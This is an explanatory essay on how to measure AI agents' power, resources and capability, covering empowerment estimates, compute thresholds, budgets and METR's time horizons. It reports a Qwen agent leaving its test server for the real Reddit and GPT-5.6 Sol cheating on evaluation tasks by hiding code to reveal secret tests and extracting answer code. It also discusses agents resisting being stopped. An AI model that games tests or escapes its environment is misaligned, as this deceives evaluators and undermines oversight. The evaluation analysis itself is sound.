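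They checked the method on two games in which the true value can be calculated. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a small grid that contains boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the descriptions varied in wording, EELMA's typical errors were 0.05 bits in Gridworld and 0.13 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for direct counting.

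Agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward in the two games. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting an agent remember more of its previous steps raised its effective empowerment.

The results in more realistic environments were mixed. WebArena is a set of tasks on copies of websites, and τ-bench tests customer-service agents that use software tools.

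| Environment | Agents compared | Empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: Shopping | The same four | No clear relationship |
| τ-bench: airline | Three sizes of Qwen2.5 | Same order |
| τ-bench: retail | The same three | Reversed order |

When Song and colleagues pooled the WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39. That was still higher than the correlations for simple measures of how varied an agent's behavior was, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16. These results are encouraging, but they cover only three or four models per environment, all from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish that the relationship holds for stronger agents.

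Effective empowerment did not always track task success. Shopping tasks involve reasoning about prices, so an agent could move around the site easily and still give the wrong answer. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen earned little reward but had about as much effective empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 40% of its runs, it left the test server for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where its actions led to many different pages unrelated to the task. In the retail tests, all three models passed only 3–7% of tasks. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

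For someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a job, the Qwen result on Reddit is an error. A safety tester may disagree, because an agent that wanders out of its test environment has influence that the task score misses. In another experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a shop's administration panel. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, though EELMA wasn't told which details were valid. (The negative value is an artifact of the approximation.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

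Even a perfect estimate would count an agent's options regardless of how good they are. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Empowerment also ignores whether an agent knows how to use its options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, address this with a measure of human power, which they want AI systems to increase. A goal in their model is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each goal, they estimate the probability V that the person would reach it, given what the person knows, how well they reason and how others behave. The person's power in bits is

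W = log₂ (the sum of V^ζ over all possible goals),

where ζ, usually 2, controls how much reliability matters. A person who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

To see how this measure differs from the others, suppose each of the eight buttons leads to a different permanent state, each state is a possible goal, and the rewards used for POWER are independent and between 0 and 1.

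| Situation | POWER | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labeled buttons | 0.89 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The same buttons without labels | 0.89 | 3 bits | −3 bits |
| Eight buttons that all pick a state at random | 0.50 | 0 bits | −3 bits |

Removing the labels changes only the last measure, because POWER assumes the best choice for every goal and empowerment depends on what the buttons do, whether or not anyone knows what that is. Without labels, a person has a one-in-eight chance of reaching each goal, so the sum is 8 × (1/8)², or 1/8, which gives −3 bits. An AI that follows this metric therefore has a reason to label its buttons. If ζ were 1 instead of 2, the two situations in which the person can only guess would score 0 bits.

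In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive more of the formula from explicit requirements. For example, adding a goal that the person can't reach must not change the score, and a person's power in two unrelated situations must add up. The logarithm, which they called "somewhat arbitrary" in 2025, now follows from the requirements, as does the rule that ζ must be greater than 1. The requirements don't fix the value of ζ or the exact formula for how well someone can attain a goal. For that formula, Heitzig and Potham make a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest form, a probability that shrinks with delay.

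The measurer still has to decide what counts as a separate goal. A person who can choose between tea and coffee has 1 bit of power, but if black coffee and white coffee count as different goals, the same person has 1.58 bits. Dividing up states causes the same problem in Dreamland.

Heitzig and Potham also have to choose how to combine several people's scores fairly. Their formula gives more weight to people with little power. With one of their suggested settings, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2, while a person with 5 bits and another with 1 have a combined score of 0.91, although both pairs have 6 bits in total.

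## Stating the agent's resources, access and opposition

Armstrong remarked that, under Yudkowsky's formula, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and a naive search program spread across the internet has more than a much better program on one old computer. He didn't consider this a fault, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances.

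Suppose the king and the peasant both want a way across a river. The king orders a bridge. By default a crossing that good would appear one time in 1,024, so he scores 10 bits. The peasant talks the neighbors into laying stepping stones, which has a default probability of 1/16, and scores 4 bits. The table adds what each might achieve in the other's place:

| | On the throne | In the cottage |
|---|---|---|
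| Foolish king | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| Brilliant peasant | 14 bits | 4 bits |

The king could do more damage than the peasant this week, with 10 bits to the peasant's 4, so he is the one to watch. For choosing the next ruler, the relevant figures are in the left column, where the peasant is ahead.

A company that plans to give an agent more access has to test the agent with that access. For example, to find out what the agent would do with the company's passwords, a tester has to give it the passwords, or realistic copies of them, during the test.

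One reader of Armstrong's remark wanted to measure potential achievement, so that the agent's surroundings wouldn't affect the score. Another suggested taking the agent's worst or average result over a stated set of starting positions. The peasant scores higher either way, with a worst result of 4 bits against 1 and an average of 9 against 5.5. Such a score is closer to a measure of capability than of power. The peasant does better from both positions, so the choice of positions doesn't affect the ranking here, but it would for an agent that codes well and negotiates badly.

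### Exhaustive search

Because the formula ignores effort, exhaustive search gets the maximum score if it has unlimited time. A critic in *How to measure optimisation power* saw no point in a measure that rewards a "brain-dead algorithm". Armstrong replied that the formula includes time indirectly, because it scores only what the agent achieves. If someone will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its search takes longer than that, the AI scores zero. The critic answered that the definition has to include the time limit, since otherwise the same search gets one score after 10 minutes and another after 10 years.

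Suppose a program checks a million options a second in random order and keeps the best. In 10 minutes it tries 600 million options, which typically scores about 29 bits. In 10 years it would score about 48, since each doubling of the time adds only one bit. If there are just 2⁴⁰ options, the program finishes in under 13 days and scores the full 40 bits. Armstrong's zero also assumes that the program outputs nothing until it finishes. A program that outputs its best option so far would keep most of its score.

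Armstrong ultimately held that the score belongs to a whole system, made up of the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it. The definition fails only when used to measure the optimization power of an algorithm by itself. This answers the critic, but it means a score is incomplete without the hardware and the time limit.

### Efficiency and the price of resources

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across domains. Dividing by resources accounts for efficiency but not for the range of domains. Evolution is wasteful but works across domains, as it produced both bees and beavers. A bee lacks this range because it builds hives and never dams, while a person who watches bees and beavers can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also lacked range because it could only play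 chess.

A reader objected to the word "efficient" with an example. If a supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grader, and a phone thinks at the level of a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources, most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. The objection is right about ordinary usage, and a measurer can avoid the argument by reporting results and resources separately.

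Combining them into one number is harder. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing by total resources is "handwaving". He imagines one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably better designed. A random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to gain the extra 40 bits, while the second mind needed only twice as many operations.

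Different kinds of resources also need prices so that they can be added together. Suppose agent A solves a task with 10 hours of processor time and 40 units of memory, and agent B solves it with 20 hours and 10 units. If an hour costs $1 and a unit of memory costs 10 cents, A is cheaper, at $14 against $21. If a unit of memory costs 50 cents, B is cheaper, at $25 against $30.

Hanson proposed using the economist's production function, which describes how output on a task changes with each input. Yudkowsky doubted that this would solve the pricing problem. Market prices depend on the judgment of the people who trade, so we can't use them to measure how clever the whole economy is. Observing the agent doesn't help much either. If an agent would give up two units of processing for one of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the agent may be half as good at using its processor. Information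 is even harder to price, because a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first.

Yudkowsky suggested that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That ordering leaves A and B unranked. But Hanson's idea is useful even without a single price for everything, because a tester can vary one resource and plot the results. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly suggests asking whether a mind can benefit from additional resources at all.

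### When people try to stop the agent

Exhaustive search does much worse against opponents. Armstrong noted that its optimization power would fall close to zero if competent agents were trying to derail it. He also considered an "opposed" version of the measure, which is the optimization power of a system given that humans want to stop it from achieving its goals. Four imaginary agents show what this adds:

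| Agent | Unopposed | Opposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on one server that people can unplug | 20 bits | 1 bit | 19 bits |
| Runs on many servers in many countries | 20 bits | 17 bits | 3 bits |
| Very capable, but wants only a sonnet in Andromeda | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Broken, and does nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The opposed score, unlike the ordinary score, separates the first two agents. But Armstrong noted that a highly powerful system with a nearly unreachable goal still scores very low, even if people would struggle to stop it from seizing rockets and factories along the way. He wondered whether the difference between the two scores would work better. That difference doesn't help with the last two agents, because opponents can't lower the score of an agent that never succeeds.

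A tester could instead score the agent on something it can reach, such as the number of servers it controls after a week. This would catch the Andromeda agent if its plan requires servers. However, the tester's ranking would then differ from the agent's own.

The measurer also has to decide whether to include the agent's opponents in the default distribution. Suppose someone forgets to lock a vault one night in a thousand, and posting guards cuts the chance of an open vault to one in a million. An agent that opens the guarded vault scores about 10 bits if the default leaves out the guards and about 20 if it includes them. If the default includes opponents, their opposition can raise a successful agent's score.

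A contest between agents avoids the default distribution. One participant in *How to measure optimisation power* suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end. He added that this makes sense only if the ranking is robust, so that an agent with a much higher rank nearly always wins. The rules also affect the outcome. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table if he had been free to use any means. One agent's goal may also be harder than the other's, as when one wants to protect a vase and the other wants to break it. Repeating the contest with the goals swapped would show whether the agent or the goal made the difference.

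### What a running budget buys

A budget for running the agent is easier to state than the strength of its opponents. FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics test, shows how much the budget can affect a score. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

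Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The increase from 2 to 5 comes partly from the extra money and partly from counting a conjecture as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the success rates in the table held for a single well-funded attempt at each conjecture, Astra would solve about 3 on average. Still, every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300.

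Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, conclude that "spending more finds more", though they call for a systematic study. Their results also suggest a limit, since none of their 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures succeeded, with two to five attempts at each.

#### Prices and failed attempts

A limit in dollars makes the score depend on a price list. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so the software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had in fact cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the costs afterwards and threw out a solution to problem 1, because it had cost $405. Different limits would have given the same run different scores:

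| Limit per conjecture | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|
| $200 | 0 |
| $240 | 1 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $500 | 3 |

If OpenAI had charged 40% more, Astra would have scored 0 at the $300 limit with the same proofs. These figures hold only if the agent would have worked the same way under every limit. It might have paced itself differently, because it could see how much of its budget remained, and the display still showed about $140 left when the true limit had passed.

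Part of the budget also pays for writing the proof in Lean, so an agent could find a correct argument and run out of money before finishing the Lean version. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

Leaving out the cost of failed attempts makes an agent look far cheaper than it is. Astra's two official successes cost $465, or about $233 each, but about $10,000 each when failed attempts are included. OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems for about $2,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi points out that the cost should also include the failed attempts and some of the model's development.

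#### Results with other budgets

First Proof (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, ran Astra alone and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, on ten problems in October 2026. Astra alone gave 7 correct answers for $36. ProofCouncil gave 9 for $1,888, so getting two more correct answers raised the total cost to about 52 times as much. In the previous batch, ProofCouncil got 7 right for $3,200. The batches contained different problems, but the drop from $3,200 to $36 for 7 correct answers suggests that a result at a fixed budget can go out of date quickly.

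A test's computing budget matters for release decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that if newer models make better use of extra computing while they run, a test with a limited budget gives only a lower bound on what they can do. If older models benefit too, evaluators would also need to correct the past trend they compare a new model with.

By October 29, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. When it announced the benchmark, Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results. Without knowing the number of attempts and their cost, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement over 2 conjectures came from a better model and how much from more spending.

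### Training compute as a proxy

Legislators have mostly set thresholds for another resource, the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses the same threshold to define frontier models.

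The EU figure now has legal force. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Compute is convenient as a proxy because a developer can estimate it before training begins, nobody has to design a test, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the approach made sense when training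 compute largely determined capability and only a few laboratories could run such long computations.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, and compute is only an indirect measure of those. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that training thresholds can restrain dangerous AI only if advanced models require large computer clusters that someone monitors and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

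#### Better training methods

Better algorithms weaken the second condition by reducing the compute a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the EU threshold in about three years and four months.

More developers can now afford large training runs. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the industry would probably soon have tens of models above the EU threshold, which reflects the technology of 2023. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that are ordinary by current standards and miss smaller ones that are dangerous. Raising it would exclude more of the ordinary models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

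The Commission can change the figure without new legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the figure.

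#### Copying and reuse

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. If the larger model took 10²⁶ operations to train and the smaller one took 10²⁴, the smaller model's own training is far below both thresholds, but its total is above both if regulators add the larger model's compute. Regulators therefore have to specify which operations count. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

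#### Longer running time

A developer can also let a model work for longer instead of changing its training. Ansari suggests, without a measurement, that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many times. When a computer can check the answers, one success is enough, and a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in sixty attempts about 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the chance is zero, and the 172 failed attempts on Erdős conjectures may include such cases.

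Ansari compares the EU law, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes obligations based on the compute a model uses after training. This loophole differs from distillation because the training records are complete and accurate, but still don't show what the model can do when it is run with a lot of compute.

#### Training in many places

The other condition, that training requires large, monitored clusters, fails if developers can spread a training run over many small clusters. The total compute might still exceed the legal threshold, but a regulator who watches only large clusters wouldn't detect the run. *The Closing Window* considers monitoring smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, which a competent developer might disguise.

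Ansari concludes that thresholds remain a useful first screen but can't regulate what happens after training. That is fair if few dangerous models fall below them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a more pessimistic view from the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". If she is right, nobody knows how many dangerous models the thresholds miss. Regulators could find out by also testing a sample of models below the thresholds.

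### Access and autonomy

Neither compute nor a test score shows an agent's resources, its access or the opposition it faces. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly criticizes company safety frameworks and compute thresholds for specifying what developers must do as capability rises but hardly addressing who else may obtain that capability. It proposes using existing thresholds and evaluations to assign limits on access.

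An evaluator can at least describe an agent's access. In the Erdős test, the agent had a command line, a text editor, mathematical software, and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It could delegate work to other agents but had no internet connection. Given these details and the limits on money and time, a reader can understand fairly precisely what the score of 2 refers to.

Turning such a list into a number can mislead. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither the collection of papers nor the more elaborate agent software improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools. Counting tools would have given the better-equipped agent a higher score, even though its extra access didn't make it more accurate in that test.

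Permissions are also hard to count because they work in combination. Suppose a tester asks an agent to rent a server and varies whether it has an internet connection and a payment card:

| | No card | Card |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | 0% | 0% |
| Internet | 5%, using free trials | 90% |

The card adds nothing without the internet and 85 percentage points with it, so the tester can't add a fixed value for it to a total. The practical method is to test the agent with the permissions it will have and again with those it might gain. The second test matters because agents don't always stay within the access they are given, as when the Qwen agent left its test server for the real Reddit.

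The number of hours an agent works without supervision means little unless the evaluator also states how much the agent can do in an hour. Suppose an agent can place ten orders a minute, each for up to $50, and a person checks its work every two hours. It could spend $60,000 between checks. Checking every ten minutes would reduce that to $5,000, and a total spending limit of $300 would hold it to $300 however rarely anyone checked. A spending limit is easier to set than to interpret, though, because it doesn't limit the harm the agent could do with what it buys.

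An agent's time without supervision can be mistaken for a measure of its ability when it only shows how long the agent was allowed to run. First Proof gave every system 24 hours without human input. A system built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 spent about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. Astra got 7 of the 10 problems right under the same time limit. An evaluator therefore needs to report what the agent accomplished as well as how long it worked alone.

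A description of access is accurate only while the restrictions hold. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and finds that companies already run the basic technology for fifteen of them. But he rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely his own judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Fine-tuning a model can also remove the restrictions built into it, although those on the surrounding platform may survive.

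## Reducing task results to one number

Testing an agent can produce more than a thousand passes and failures, and most readers want one figure. The best-known such figure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with a success rate of 50%. The hours indicate how hard the task is for people, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

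### From tasks to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are short, and the quickest take a person about a second. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and 5 come from RE-Bench, which tests research engineering. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

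A task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A better example of a long task is writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and METR's data list the human time as 23 hours 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

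To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Leaving out failed attempts makes a task look too short if the people who gave up would have needed longer. If METR has no usable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

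METR then chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small set of development tasks. In the main test, the model makes six attempts at each task, with limits on time and output, and each attempt either passes or fails. The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's human length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. Tasks in a family of n similar ones each get a weight of 1/√n, so sixteen versions of one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

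### The success level

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite of 170 tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

These two figures are enough to work out the slope. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so they fall by a factor of 4 as task length rises from 27 to 289 minutes. That is a 10.7-fold increase, or 3.42 doublings, so each doubling divides the odds by 4^(1/3.42), or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the slope is about 0.4 in log odds per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a β of 0.58 in METR's formula.

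The same curve then gives a horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations, and the last one is hardly believable, but they show how much the headline figure depends on the choice of 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar and argues that unreliability is the main problem with current AI.

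METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. An agent would have to complete about 300 tasks without a failure before a tester could claim 99% success with 95% confidence. METR also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. Either horizon therefore works for someone who wants to know how fast agents are improving. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who wants to give an agent half-hour jobs without checking the results, though it still allows one failure in five.

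An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

### The people timed

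METR's contractors and the agents both start without knowing the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If METR had timed specialists who were ten times as fast on every task, Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 29 minutes.

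If specialists had been faster by the same factor on every task, every model's horizon would have shrunk by that factor and the growth rate would have stayed the same. Growth would have been slower if specialists gained more on long tasks than on short ones. For example, if they were twice as fast on five-minute tasks but ten times as fast on five-hour tasks, a horizon that rose from five minutes to five hours would instead have risen from two and a half minutes to half an hour, a 12-fold increase rather than a 60-fold one.

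Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That is evidence of their competence, but it doesn't address the size of the sample. The small sample is a weakness for the longest tasks, because METR has human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

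The other 26 have estimated lengths. According to METR's own analysis, about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. Timing a single person isn't much more accurate, as about 80% of those times are within a factor of three.

### The treatment of cheating

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

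Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | |

Suppose that, in six attempts at a long task, an agent solves it honestly twice, cheats three times and fails once. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts and 83% if cheating counts as success. The suite has so few long tasks that a handful of results like this can move the whole curve. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

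The choice also changes Sol's rank. The news site Transformer noted in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. At 71 hours, it would be well ahead of both.

Counting cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend, because the human times measure how long people take to do the task properly. A person who used the same bug might have finished in minutes. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done as asked, but it may understate Sol's capability, since an agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

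METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

### Too few long tasks

METR can only locate an agent's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent fails. The longest task in the suite takes less than 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

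With so few long tasks, changing the suite can affect the measured horizon as much as changing the model. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the measured doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the larger suite narrowed the uncertainty. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, while the top of its confidence interval dropped from 21 hours to 12.

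With less data, the estimate also depends more on how the curve is fitted. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026).

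The same mechanism can give a better agent a lower score. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered agent did at least as well on every task. Under the formula, a strong model should almost never fail an easy task, so a few careless failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter length. The 80% horizon rose, as it should, nearly doubling to more than two hours.

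METR tried several other reasonable choices on the same model:

| How METR analyses Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that aren't public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The correction is necessary because METR has probably overestimated the times of the tasks it lists as longest, just as the top scorer among fifty agents was probably lucky. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extended that trend back to zero error. It warns that the result is very uncertain.

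The second adjustment depends on a few tasks. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public, Opus 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time on average and Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The improvement may well be real, and if so, leaving the tasks out would understate Opus 4.6's ability. But a model's horizon shouldn't change by almost five hours because of so few tasks.

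All of these figures lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so quoting "12 hours" without the interval implies far more precision than METR claims.

In May 2026 METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. Marcus rightly pointed out that the chart still had plenty of room at 80% success instead of 50%, in response to readers who thought Mythos had broken it. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at 4 hours, while METR's figures imply about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. The suite can therefore still distinguish the two models at 80%, though it can't measure how far beyond 16 hours Mythos would get at 50%.

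METR has since used other tests as well. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

In 2025 Marcus called the time a task takes humans a flawed basis for the whole chart. Some tasks that take people a long time are easy for a model, and some that people do quickly are hard for it. METR itself describes human time as a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

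In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The assumption held up fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

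Another criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin lists ways they differ from real work, which METR acknowledges in its own paper. A program has to score the result, which leaves little room for judgment. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, few tasks require it to economize on a scarce resource, and few penalize a mistake severely.

METR accepts most of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, so it rejects the idea that an 8-hour horizon would let AI do every job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, though often with weaker data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically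 valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's replies give better support for the trend than for any particular number of hours.

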